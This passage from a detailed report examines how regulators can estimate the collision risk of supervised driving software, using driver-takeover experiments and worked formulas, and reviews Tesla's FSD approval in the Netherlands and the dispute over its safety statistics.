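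Eye-movement studies suggest the same thing, though they compare automated with manual driving and don't follow drivers as they become familiar with a car. According to *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems scatter their gaze more, look less at the centre of the road, and glance less often at places where danger might appear.

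Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving between March and July 2024. One had fallen asleep on the highway for a few seconds. Another described zoning out until "you could not even remember that you're driving". A third described supervising the car as babysitting. One user said that at some junctions the car did the same thing 98 times out of 100, and then did something different "out of the blue".

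Several users became more watchful after the car made a mistake, which fits the experiments. One said they had to rebuild their trust after each software update because the car's behavior had changed. Some protected themselves by switching the system on only where they knew it worked well, and one regularly drove without it to stay in practice.

These interviews can't provide a miss probability. Mukherjee and colleagues recruited users through social media and personal referrals. All 17 had used the system for at least six months, and 15 used it for at least 90% of their driving. People who had tried it and given up, perhaps after a fright, were not eligible. The software has also changed since 2024. The interviews are better evidence of what an experiment should include, such as drowsiness and a familiar junction where the car suddenly does something new.

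### What driver monitoring can measure

Manufacturers try to reduce the miss probability by monitoring the driver. A camera can detect where the eyes and head are pointing and whether the eyes are closed. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect touch or measure force. The car uses these measurements to infer whether the driver is paying attention.

On the Swedish track, a researcher in the back seat watched the drivers on video and triggered a reminder when they looked away too long or too often. The reminders kept their eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel, yet 28% still crashed. A camera can show that a driver is looking at a bag of rubbish, but not that the driver believes the car will steer around it.

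Gaze data are still useful when measured over a longer period. Tivesten and co-authors examined the half hour before the event and found three patterns associated with crashing: looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. The first was the most common, occurring in 70% of the drivers who crashed. Checking only whether a driver's eyes are on the road would detect that pattern but miss the second, so a good monitoring system needs to measure more than the current direction of gaze.

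Having hands on the wheel is a weaker sign that a driver would take over in time. Two Tesla users in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complain that the car prompted them to hold the wheel when they already were, and Mukherjee and colleagues cite other interviews in which users found the check easy to get around. But holding the wheel may help with some failures. Pipkorn and colleagues mention an experiment by Llaneras and co-authors in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road then had to hold the wheel, and more of them caught the car when it drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers holding the wheel can resist a wrong turn almost by reflex, but they have to decide to steer around a stationary car.

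The remaining problem is that buyers may misunderstand the system. *Preface to the Special Issue*, which introduces research on driver monitoring, lists wrong ideas about what these systems can do and confusion about which mode they are in as common issues. A quiz on the manual wouldn't reliably reveal them. The drivers on the track had just heard that the car might not handle objects in its lane, but most of those who crashed still expected it to, apparently because it had driven faultlessly for half an hour.

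Victor and colleagues conclude that a car should either not rely on the driver at all, or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead and share control. The faster reactions under shared steering give the second option some support. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* staged a malfunction in a simulator and concluded that drivers are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to recognise the danger themselves. It recommends that the car warn them before it enters a bend it may not be able to handle.

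An assessor should therefore accept monitoring as a way to reduce one cause of misses, but ask for staged failures to measure the reduction. The volunteers must be monitored in the same way as buyers will be. If a researcher watches them on video and the production car only checks the steering wheel, the experiment will make the product look safer than it is.

### Choosing a range

Any calculation that used the Swedish result would carry considerable uncertainty. With 76 drivers, the result's 95% interval runs from about 18% to 39%, and that interval accounts only for chance variation in who took part.

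Buyers could fail to take over in time less often than the volunteers did. The experimenters chose a difficult case, in which the car in front hid an object until three seconds before impact, and many real failures leave more time. The volunteers had never driven this car before, whereas some owners learn where their car tends to fail. The volunteers may also have expected the safety driver in the back seat to step in.

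Buyers could also fail to take over more often than the volunteers did. The volunteers knew they were in an experiment, most of them had training that few buyers get, and someone was checking their attention. The track test lasted half an hour, whereas buyers have years to become complacent and may drive home tired after a night shift.

These biases don't conveniently cancel out, so the manufacturer has to estimate them. For the example fleet, suppose that 5 of the 14 silent failures are as sudden as the one on the track, and that drivers in a second experiment miss 5% of the slower kind. The miss probability for a driver who is watching the road is then:

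(5 × 28% + 9 × 5%) / 14 = 13%

Suppose also that recordings from instrumented cars show experienced users looking away, for long enough to miss such a failure, 10% of the time. If they miss every failure that happens then, the total is:

10% + 90% × 13% = 22%

The assessor repeats the sum with favourable and unfavourable figures. If watching drivers miss 18% of sudden failures and 2% of slower ones, and never look away for long, the result is 8%. If they miss 39% and 10%, and look away 20% of the time, it is 36%. Apart from the results of the track experiment, these inputs are made up, so it makes sense to round outwards. The same approach gives ranges for the other cases:

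| What the buyer faces | Low | Main estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failure at Level 2 | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Silent failure at Level 3 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Takeover request at either level | 1% | 5% | 15% |

The second row is so high because a Level 3 buyer may be watching a film. If buyers look at the road a fifth of the time, and catch half of the silent failures that happen while they are looking, they miss 90% of all silent failures. The third row allows for late or clumsy responses. A Level 2 buyer, who should already be watching the road, will probably do better than a Level 3 buyer, but using the same cautious range for both does little harm.

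A manufacturer that wants narrower ranges can pay for more experiments, but it has to choose the right ones. If it repeated the track test with 760 drivers and again found that 28% crashed, the interval would shrink to about 25% to 31%, but the result would still describe people after half an hour in the car. Lending instrumented cars to 100 people for a year, then staging one failure for each of them on a track, would give a wider interval but a more relevant estimate.

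## Combining the evidence for each level of automation

From the replays, the manufacturer estimates that the example fleet's vehicle would have 10 collisions per million km if nobody took over, and the staged takeovers give it a range for how often buyers would fail to take over in time. How to combine these estimates depends on what the buyer has to do, so each level of automation needs its own calculation.

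### The sum at Level 2

At Level 2 the buyer has to catch every error, so the basic formula for a car with a human in the seat applies, with one term added:

collision rate = (unsupervised collision rate × miss probability) + collisions that the automation or the takeovers add

If buyers have a miss probability of 5%, the first part comes to 10 × 5% = 0.5 collisions per million km, half the human benchmark of 1. At 10% it equals the benchmark, and at 20% it comes to 2.0, double the benchmark.

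The second part covers collisions that the replays can't reveal. A driver startled by a harmless steering correction may jerk the wheel and hit a car in the next lane. Another may believe the system is still steering after it has switched off. The car may also brake for a shadow so suddenly that the vehicle behind hits it before anyone can react. The example fleet had no such collisions, but that only rules out rates above 1.5 per million km. Buyers will also probably take over more clumsily than test drivers.

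Suppose buyers take control 200 times per million km, the rate of disengagements in the test, and 1 in 1,000 of these takeovers causes a collision. These collisions add 0.2 per million km to the total and lower the break-even miss probability from 10% to 8%.

Someone must also decide how long after a takeover a collision still counts. The safety engineer Koopman (2025) points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla counts a collision only if its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software was active within the 5 seconds before it, whereas the American regulator's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over, swerves, loses control and hits a tree 8 seconds after the takeover, the collision counts under the regulator's rule but not under Tesla's.

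The interval for the unsupervised collision rate, 6.1 to 15.4 per million km, carries straight through the multiplication:

| Miss probability | Collision rate at 6.1 | Collision rate at 10 | Collision rate at 15.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The vehicle beats the benchmark over the whole interval if buyers miss less than about 6.5%, and fails over the whole interval if they miss more than about 16%. Between those rates, the result depends on how many collisions happened to occur in one set of replays.

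A more exact sum uses separate miss probabilities for the two kinds of failure. In the main estimates, buyers miss 20% of silent failures and 5% of requests. The first part of the sum is then 7 × 20% + 3 × 5% = 1.55 collisions per million km. The favourable ends of the two ranges give 0.38, and the unfavourable ends give 3.25. A Level 2 sale is therefore possible on this evidence, but only if buyers supervise better than in the main estimates.

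### Levels 3 and 4

Because a Level 3 buyer may look away from the road, a cautious assessor counts all 7 silent failures per million km as collisions and gives the buyer credit only for responding to requests. If buyers miss 10% of those, which is between the main estimate and the unfavourable one, the sum is:

7 + (3 × 10%) = 7.3 collisions per million km

Assuming that buyers occasionally glance at the road changes the result little. If they miss 90% of silent failures and 5% of requests, the collision rate is still 6.45 per million km. Even if the true rate of silent failures is at the lower end of its interval, 3.8 per million km, and buyers miss only 80% of them, silent failures alone would cause three times as many collisions as the benchmark allows.

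At Level 4 nobody responds to requests, so the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Suppose that in the replays of the six flagged collisions the car simply drove on after its takeover request. The manufacturer now adds a function that brings the car to a safe stop, and it resolves four of the six. Two collisions in 2 million km remain, or 1 per million km:

7 + 1 = 8 collisions per million km

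The stops add some risk too. The system issued 60 takeover requests in the test, so a Level 4 version would stop about 30 times per million km. If another vehicle ran into it at 1 in 100 of these stops, the rate would rise to 8.3.

| Collisions per million km | Level 2, buyers miss 5% | Level 2, buyers miss 20% | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From silent failures | 0.35 | 1.4 | 7 | 7 |
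| From flagged failures | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Total | 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 8 |

The same 2 million km of testing may thus support a sale at Level 2 and rule out sales at Levels 3 and 4. To sell the vehicle at Level 3, the manufacturer would have to cut silent failures from 7 to 0.7 per million km. Even that wouldn't be enough at Level 4, because failed stops alone already reach the benchmark.

The software is the same in every column, so the product that requires the most work from its buyer comes out safest only because of that work. This gives a manufacturer a reason to label its product Level 2 and assume attentive buyers, so an assessor shouldn't accept a miss probability taken from the owner's manual.

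### When the system and the human fail together

Multiplying two failure rates is an old method in reliability engineering. Suppose a cellar has two pumps and needs only one of them, and each pump is out of order one day in 100. If the breakdowns have nothing to do with each other, both pumps will be out of order one day in 10,000. If both run off the same fuse, it could be almost one day in 100. The correct rule is:

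chance that both fail = chance that one fails × chance that the other fails, given that the first has failed

A driver and a driving system can also fail from the same cause. Low sun can blind a camera and a person at the same moment. Koopman mentions reports that Tesla's system switches off in sun glare, which human drivers find difficult too.

Suppose the example fleet does 10% of its driving in low sun, and that most of its silent and flagged failures happen there (the split is made up):

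| | Good light | Low sun | Average over all driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving | 90% | 10% | |
| Unsupervised collisions per million km | 5 | 55 | 10 |
| Miss probability | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| Collisions per million km with a buyer | 0.1 | 17.6 | 1.85 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.5 collisions per million km, which is comfortably below the benchmark. The actual rate is 1.85, almost four times as high. Statisticians call the missing part the *covariance*, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high in the same conditions:

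actual rate = average collision rate × average miss probability + covariance = 0.5 + 1.35

The Level 2 formula is still correct if the miss probability is averaged over the vehicle's failures rather than its kilometres. More than half of the failures happen in low sun, so the right miss probability here is 18.5%. An experimenter who staged failures at random moments of ordinary driving would get 5%. Zhao and colleagues point out more generally that the chance of a backup succeeding, human or machine, depends on which failures reach it.

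Using the average can also make the estimated collision rate too high. Software may have trouble interpreting a police officer's hand signals, which most drivers understand at once. If buyers missed only 1% of failures in the conditions where this vehicle fails most, and about 5.4% elsewhere, their average over all driving would still be 5%, but the collision rate would be 0.3 instead of 0.5. This is the best case for a Level 2 product, because the driver is good at handling the situations where the software fails most.

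An assessor can deal with the problem by doing the calculation separately for each condition and adding the results. Betschinske and colleagues similarly evaluate each kind of hazardous behaviour separately. But splitting 20 replayed collisions leaves few in each condition. In this example, 11 of them happened during 200,000 km in low sun, so the 95% interval for that condition runs from about 27 to 98 collisions per million km. An assessor can probably separate two or three conditions before the counts become too small to be useful, and should choose ones in which both the software and the driver are likely to perform worse, such as glare, darkness and heavy rain.

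### Why better software may bring a smaller gain

Engineers tend to fix the failures they see most often, which may also be the ones a supervisor catches most easily. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested how training a driving system affects its backup. They trained a neural network to drive a car in a simulator and saved it at five stages of training. The backup was a separate program that used a laser scanner to detect obstacles and could brake in an emergency.

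Each of the five versions drove 2,400 simulated trips without the backup. In a replay of the same trips, the backup could brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The share of crashes it prevented is its *coverage*, which is 1 minus the miss probability.

These are the results for the second and fifth versions, in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
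|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the backup | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the backup | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version crashed 26% less than the second when it drove alone, but 18% more when it had the backup. Across the study's four kinds of traffic, combining the fifth version's crash rate with the second version's coverage would have given an estimate that was 39% too low.

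These numbers don't apply to real cars, and Terrosi and colleagues don't suggest that they do. Their car crashed every kilometre or two without the backup, and the backup was a program. Training also helped overall, since the fifth version with the backup was safer than the first in all four kinds of traffic. But the study shows that improving the driving software can make the complete vehicle more dangerous. The backup couldn't get bored or come to trust the car, so its coverage fell only because the remaining crashes were harder to prevent. A human supervisor would also be left with these harder crashes, and would probably become less attentive too.

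The effect on a Level 2 product is easy to calculate. Suppose engineers make the example fleet's software ten times better, so that the unsupervised collision rate falls from 10 to 1 per million km:

| Miss probability with the better software | Collision rate | Gain over the old rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as before | 0.05 | 10 times |
| 20% | 0.2 | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 0.5 | None |
| 80% | 0.8 | Worse than before |

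The gain disappears if the miss probability rises by the same factor as the software improves. A rise from 5% to 50% is plausible because, with the better software, a buyer who drives 10,000 km a year would encounter one of these failures only about once a century.

The miss probability can't exceed 100%, so the total collision rate can't exceed the unsupervised rate, leaving aside collisions that takeovers cause. Once the unsupervised rate is below the benchmark, the total stays below it even if the buyer is asleep. The most dangerous stage is therefore in the middle, when the software is good enough for people to stop watching but not yet good enough to drive alone. With invented figures, a prototype with 100 unsupervised collisions per million km and a miss probability of 1% would have 1 collision per million km. A version with 10 unsupervised collisions and a miss probability of 20% would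 have 2, and one with 0.5 and 80% would have 0.4.

The worst time for a manufacturer to relax supervision would be as its software improves. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue that the safety case for a road test has to cover both the failures testers expect and how effective supervisors are in practice, given those failures. They add that a similar approach could suit highly capable semi-automated vehicles on sale to the public.

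### Koopman's warning

Koopman warns against crediting the vehicle with safety that its human supervisor supplied. His example is the safety report Tesla published in November 2025 for FSD (Supervised), its Level 2 product. According to Tesla, cars using the software on highways drove 8.9 million miles per major collision, 5.9 times the American average of 1.5 million.

Koopman objects that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features. Teslas that have those features but aren't using FSD drive 5 million miles per major collision, which cuts FSD's advantage to 1.8 times. He doesn't trust that figure either, because the report has too many other flaws.

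Even a sound figure of 1.8 would compare a person who supervises software with a person who drives. The Level 2 formula shows how little it would reveal about the software. Take Tesla's 8.9 million miles at face value, and suppose that drivers could have prevented every collision by taking over in time:

| Drivers' miss probability | Miles per major collision if nobody took over | Compared with the American average |
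|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89,000 | 17 times worse |
| 5% | 445,000 | 3.4 times worse |
| 20% | 1.8 million | Slightly better |

Driving more supervised miles doesn't show how many collisions the driver prevented. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that Tesla's customers passed 10 billion miles with FSD in May 2026, and says that the safety figures for the supervised product aren't comparable to unsupervised driving. That distance can give a very precise collision rate, but only for the car and its driver together.

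Drivers also add safety by choosing when to use the system. Koopman expects them to use FSD mostly where driving is easy and to drive the harder miles themselves. If the software switches off in sun glare, the person drives through the glare, and any collision there may be recorded as happening under human driving. A Level 4 vehicle would have to handle the glare itself or stop.

Waymo's taxis have no human in the driver's seat, so their record comes much closer to measuring the vehicle alone. Koopman quotes Waymo's claim that its taxis have 79% fewer crashes that open an airbag than its human benchmark, which makes them 4.8 times better. This figure is not directly comparable to Tesla's 5.9, because the two companies use different benchmarks and Tesla's figure includes the driver's help.

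Engineering documents can also hide the human driver's contribution to safety. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* explains that safety arguments for driver assistance assume a driver will correct the vehicle's misbehaviour, including equipment faults, in time. For example, the engineers who designed a car's power steering may have accepted a fault because a driver could hold the wheel harder. If another company turns that car into a driverless taxi, the taxi's software has to deal with the fault, and the company's engineers may never have seen the original analysis.

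The ISO 21448 standard allows a similar omission. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, a manufacturer doesn't have to analyse a hazardous behaviour further if people can generally control the hazards it creates. That is reasonable for a Level 2 product, but if the manufacturer reuses the analysis for Level 4, the analysis will be missing the hazards that a person used to control. The example fleet's rate of 8 at Level 4 may be too low because a test driver who steadied the car after a tyre burst would have left no trace of a software failure.

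Supervised records are still useful despite this warning. At Level 2, the risk to be judged is that of the car and its driver together, so a fair record of ordinary buyers using the car would be better evidence than any figure obtained by multiplying two estimates. Koopman's objection applies when a company uses a supervised record to argue that the driver is no longer necessary, or replaces professional test drivers with buyers and expects the record to stay the same.

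### Which input to test next

Of everything in the Level 2 sum, the manufacturer has directly measured only the distance driven. The absence of collisions and the 400 disengagements are measurements too, but they enter the sum only through the replays. The other inputs are partly modelled or assumed. The table starts from the main estimate of 1.55 collisions per million km and changes one input at a time:

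| Input | Basis | Range | Resulting Level 2 collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failures that lead to a collision | Modelled from recorded events | 3.8–11.7 per million km | 0.9–2.5 |
| Flagged failures that lead to a collision | Modelled from recorded events | 1.1–6.5 per million km | 1.5–1.7 |
| Other road users' reactions in the replays | Assumed | Half a second sooner or later | 1.2–2.2 |
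| Buyers' miss probability for silent failures | Partly measured on a track, partly assumed | 5–40% | 0.5–3.0 |
| Buyers' miss probability for takeover requests | Assumed, with some guidance from experiments | 1–15% | 1.4–1.9 |
| Collisions that takeovers cause | Assumed | 0–0.5 per million km | 1.6–2.1 |

For a Level 2 sale, the probability that buyers miss a silent failure most deserves further testing, because it affects the result most and can put the vehicle clearly above or below the benchmark. With the other inputs at their main estimates, the vehicle meets the benchmark only if buyers miss no more than 12% of silent failures. If the manufacturer stages failures for 100 representative buyers and 5 of them crash, the upper end of the 95% interval is 11%, just within that limit. The staged failures have to match the vehicle's real ones, including the share that happen in low sun, or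 the experiment will repeat the mistake of multiplying averages.

The same experiment would waste money for a Level 3 sale, because no plausible result would bring the rate near the benchmark. The manufacturer instead has to reduce silent failures and then test the new software version. For Level 4, it also needs a better estimate of how often the safe stop works, since four successes in six attempts are consistent with a success rate anywhere from 22% to 96%. It can improve that estimate fairly cheaply by repeating the stops on a test track.

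## Deciding whether the evidence supports a sale

The authority has to approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. A checklist helps it avoid approving a vehicle based on one impressive part of the evidence when another part is missing.

### A checklist for the decision

| Item | What the authority should ask | Example fleet, if sold at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed level | What must the buyer do, and do the design and the manual fit that? | Supervise constantly |
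| Target | Which collision rate must the vehicle match or beat? | 1 per million km |
| Evidence for the system | How often would it crash if nobody took over? | 10 per million km, from replays |
| Evidence for the human | How often would ordinary buyers fail to prevent those crashes? | 20% of silent failures and 5% of takeover requests, partly assumed |
| Independence | Who checked the data, and could they see all of it? | An outside assessor with the full log |
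| Conditions of sale | Which limits on use do the estimates depend on? | None proposed yet |

With an estimate of 1.55 collisions per million km at Level 2, the authority should refuse the sale for now and ask the manufacturer to stage failures for about 100 representative buyers.

Conditions can make a sale acceptable, but they may also change the target. Suppose the example fleet has 2 silent failures per million km on motorways instead of 7, and the same 3 flagged failures. With the same buyers, a motorway-only version would have 0.55 collisions per million km. That meets the original target, but the version fails when compared with human drivers on motorways, who have 0.5 in the earlier example.

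### What the Dutch authority approved

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands, the system's first approval in Europe. Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving there. The system steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road. RDW stresses that the car isn't self-driving and that the driver remains responsible, which makes this a Level 2 feature.

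European manufacturers need *type approval*, an authority's permission for a model or component before it goes on sale. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them afterwards.

UN Regulation No. 171 sets the rules for *driver control assistance systems* like Tesla's, which help to steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge. According to Živě.cz's *Autonomní Tesly budou příští rok jezdit i v Evropě*, a preview of the original rules from March 2024, the car should warn a driver who has let go of the wheel for about five seconds to hold it again, and add a sound or vibration if the driver doesn't respond. The car can lock out a driver who keeps relying on the system too much. The manufacturer must also collect data and report to the authority once a year.

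FSD doesn't fit these rules. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of its evidence for the European application, lists five exemptions that the company requested from the regulation's first amended version. They would allow the system to:

- start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself on motorways, without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as the car can monitor the driver visually
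- do the same on other roads
- start a manoeuvre even if the car has just warned the driver for inattention
- corner harder than the regulation allows
- exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to keep up with traffic.

Tesla argues that rules written for predictable, rule-based software don't suit a neural network that has learned from human driving. That explains why the company needs exemptions, but the authority must still establish that the system is safe without the restrictions. The third exemption needs the most evidence because it removes a protection when the driver is least likely to catch a mistake.

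### How the exemption works

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation lets new technology onto the market even if it conflicts with existing requirements. The procedure has four steps:

1. The manufacturer shows a national authority that the technology is at least as safe, and protects the environment at least as well, as the current requirements. This is how the Finnish transport agency Traficom describes the test.
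2. The authority may grant a provisional approval for its own country. Other countries can recognise it.
3. The authority asks the European Commission to authorise the technology throughout the EU. National experts vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population.
4. If the vote succeeds, the approval becomes valid in every member state. If it fails, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and takes the national approvals based on it with it, according to the Danish road authority, as cited in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*.

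A positive vote on one company's product may also decide what every carmaker can offer later. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, points out in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that after such a vote, Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting the general rules, in this case by proposing amendments to UN Regulation 171.

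Other companies used this route before Tesla. RDW mentions that Ford has an Article 39 approval for hands-free driving on motorways, and BMW has an approval that combines hands-free motorway driving with automated lane changes. These are reasonable precedents for letting drivers take their hands off the wheel, but weaker ones for city streets, where the driver may have to notice a child between parked cars.

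### Eighteen months of tests

Tesla approached RDW in late 2024, and the authority says it examined and tested the system for more than 18 months. The published figures don't quite match:

| Who gives the figures | Driving in Europe | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Electrek (2026) | 1.6 million km | More than 13,000 customer ride-alongs and 4,500 track scenarios |
| RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* | 1.8 million km | More than 1,000 test runs of its own, and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and roads |
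| Tesla | 793,000 miles (1.28 million km) in eight countries | More than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities |

The distances may come from different dates. RDW doesn't confirm the 13,000 ride-alongs or the 4,500 track scenarios in its published explanations, so both figures are best attributed to a news report. Even if the 13,000 figure is right, a customer riding as a passenger isn't supervising the car, so the ride-alongs would provide little evidence of how buyers supervise it.

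RDW's own tests can show whether the car brakes for a dummy, warns an inattentive driver or obeys a traffic light in heavy rain, but they cover too little distance to establish a collision rate. If RDW had spent all 3,000 hours on public roads at an average of 50 km/h, it would have covered 150,000 km. Even with no collisions over that distance, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate would be 20 per million km. Any comparison of rates therefore has to depend largely on data from Tesla's vehicles, which RDW says it checked for completeness and accuracy. Its data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

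Tesla reports no major or minor collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in its 793,000 European test miles. Major collisions are severe ones, such as those that open an airbag, and minor ones are almost severe enough to open one. Based on Tesla's North American figures, ordinary drivers covering the same distance on the same mix of roads, in Teslas with automatic emergency braking and similar features, would have had about 0.3 major and 1.1 minor collisions. They would have had a 72% chance of no major collision. Tesla also finds that European driving is safer than North American driving, which makes the lack of reported collisions even less informative.

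The European record comes from Tesla's engineering fleet, not from buyers' cars. The published overview doesn't give an estimate, from counterfactual simulations, of how often the cars would have collided without supervision.

The fixed-route tests are more useful for finding specific weaknesses. The car passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed roughly 77. At that rate, a commuter who uses four roundabouts a day would experience a failure about every three weeks. Tesla classified none of the failures as safety-critical, and many may have been harmless hesitation, but an assessor would want to reclassify them independently, as with the discarded disengagements.

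### Evidence about the drivers

RDW bases much of its safety claim on driver monitoring. In April it said strict monitoring makes Tesla's system "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June it said the system is "at least as safe". The later claim is easier to defend, but neither establishes that people drive more safely with the system than without it.

Tesla reports that the car had warned the driver within the previous seven seconds in only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America, which it takes as a sign of high attentiveness. But that is still nearly 13 million lane changes, and the figure depends on what the monitoring system can detect. On the Swedish test track, even drivers who were looking straight at an obstacle hit it because they expected the car to act.

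In Europe, over 90% of drivers checked a mirror, side window or screen before the car crossed the lane line. Tesla concludes that the system doesn't make drivers complacent. But these were drivers of engineering vehicles, so the result is weak evidence of how someone who has owned the car for two years would behave.

None of the eight studies Tesla lists measured how many ordinary buyers catch a staged silent failure. RDW may have seen such an experiment in private. If it hasn't, the approval depends on a miss probability that nobody has measured directly, and the "evidence for the human" line of the checklist is mostly blank.

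Tesla makes a fair point that FSD should not be judged only by how well it performs manoeuvres, since the driver, the monitoring and the warnings all contribute to its safety. But this is also a reason to test the driver's contribution as carefully as the software's.

### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

*Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (Reuters, 15 June 2026) describes correspondence that Reuters obtained through public records requests. In a November 2024 letter to RDW, Tesla claimed that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads" and linked to its safety report. Soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish regulators a presentation with the claims that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives.

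Reuters had consulted 11 traffic-safety researchers, and ten of them called the figures misleading marketing rather than a serious safety study, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*. The investigation identified three problems:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if they opened an airbag, but compared them with an American rate that included much milder ones. Suppose two groups of cars each have 6 crashes per million km, and 2 of the 6 open an airbag. Counting only airbag crashes in the first group makes it look three times safer.
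- Tesla compared its cars with the much older average American vehicle, as Koopman also objected.
- The 32,000 lives assume that an FSD-equipped Tesla replaces every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and runs its own tests and analyses. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that the disputed figures had played no part in RDW's assessment, and he refused to pause or reopen the approval. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW also denied that Tesla had misled it, though it acknowledged relying partly on Tesla's data.

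These statements are compatible, because RDW could have ignored the American marketing figures and still used Tesla's European test data. RDW says it compared the European test vehicles with the most recent Teslas without FSD, which avoids the problem of old cars. But it hasn't published the results or said which events it counted, so outsiders can't tell whether the comparison avoided the other problems.

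The evidence Tesla published for the exemption is much better than the presentation it sent to Sweden. It uses the same kind of collision on both sides of the comparison, separates roads by type, and gives the number of miles and collisions for each, so readers can see how much the advantage depends on what is compared. From January to October 2025, North American cars with FSD engaged had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles.

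| Compared with | FSD's major-collision rate is lower by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Manually driven Teslas without active safety features | 5.9 |
| Manually driven Teslas with those features | 2.5 |
| The same cars, adjusted to FSD's mix of roads | 2.0 |

Two corrections, calculated from Tesla's tables, remove two thirds of FSD's original advantage. Most of the drop comes from comparing new cars with new cars. The rest comes from adjusting for road type, because people use FSD mostly on motorways, which have fewer collisions per mile.

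Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, darkness or the difficulty of the situation. These could account for the remaining factor of 2. Suppose 20% of manual driving is in snow, dense traffic or other conditions with six times the collision rate of the remaining 80%, and nobody uses FSD in those conditions. Manual driving would then have twice FSD's collision rate even if the system made no difference to safety. A gap that large seems unlikely within a single type of road, but Tesla's data can't rule it out.

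The American figures also have limited relevance to Europe. RDW says the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, yet nearly all the collision data in Tesla's evidence come from North America. The European version may be safer if it is more cautious, but showing that requires European data.

RDW has since pointed to such data, reporting in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with the approved system "without any relevant incidents". At Tesla's North American rates for FSD, there should be about three major and nine minor collisions over that distance. Dutch roads may be safer, but no collisions at all would still be surprising. RDW hasn't defined "relevant", and it may count only incidents that the system caused, in which case the record is less impressive than it sounds.

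Other countries may have been less careful with the American statistics. A Greek regulator cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" to explain Greece's plan to approve FSD, but the ministry wouldn't say whether the data came from Tesla. The Swedish authority said it looks beyond headline figures. Reuters found that Tesla lobbied Sweden for approval four days after the Dutch decision, before Swedish regulators had reviewed any documentation, according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*.

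### The European Transport Safety Council's case

In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, ETSC says that RDW's claim of a positive contribution to road safety holds only if the system brings a benefit and creates no new risks. ETSC says there is no public evidence for either. EU law already requires new cars to have crash-avoidance technology, and ETSC says independent research has found no additional benefit from assisted driving of this kind.

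This is a good objection to the way RDW describes the benefit. Automatic emergency braking works whether or not the car is steering itself, so its benefit shouldn't count towards FSD. However, Article 39 requires only equivalent safety, so RDW could be right to approve the system even if it brings no safety benefit, as long as it adds no risk.

ETSC's second condition is therefore the more important one. ETSC worries that drivers will rely too much on a system that still needs supervision, and it objects to a feature that can help them exceed the speed limit. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the Swedish Transport Administration has also urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removes that ability. Tesla's defence is that the system follows the traffic. In 708 randomly selected European samples in which the car exceeded the detected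 limit, it drove no faster than the median surrounding vehicle in 98% of the high-speed cases. But if the surrounding drivers are speeding too, a car that keeps pace with them will hit a pedestrian harder than one driving at the limit.

ETSC has also asked governments to wait for open deliberation and for evidence from Dutch roads, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026). Waiting could allow crashes that the system would have prevented, and it leaves Dutch road users to bear the risk of producing the evidence. But the Netherlands has already taken that risk, so other countries can learn from its experience with little risk to their own road users, provided that RDW publishes its findings. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* adds that Europe has no equivalent of the American NTSB to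 investigate crashes independently.

### The vote

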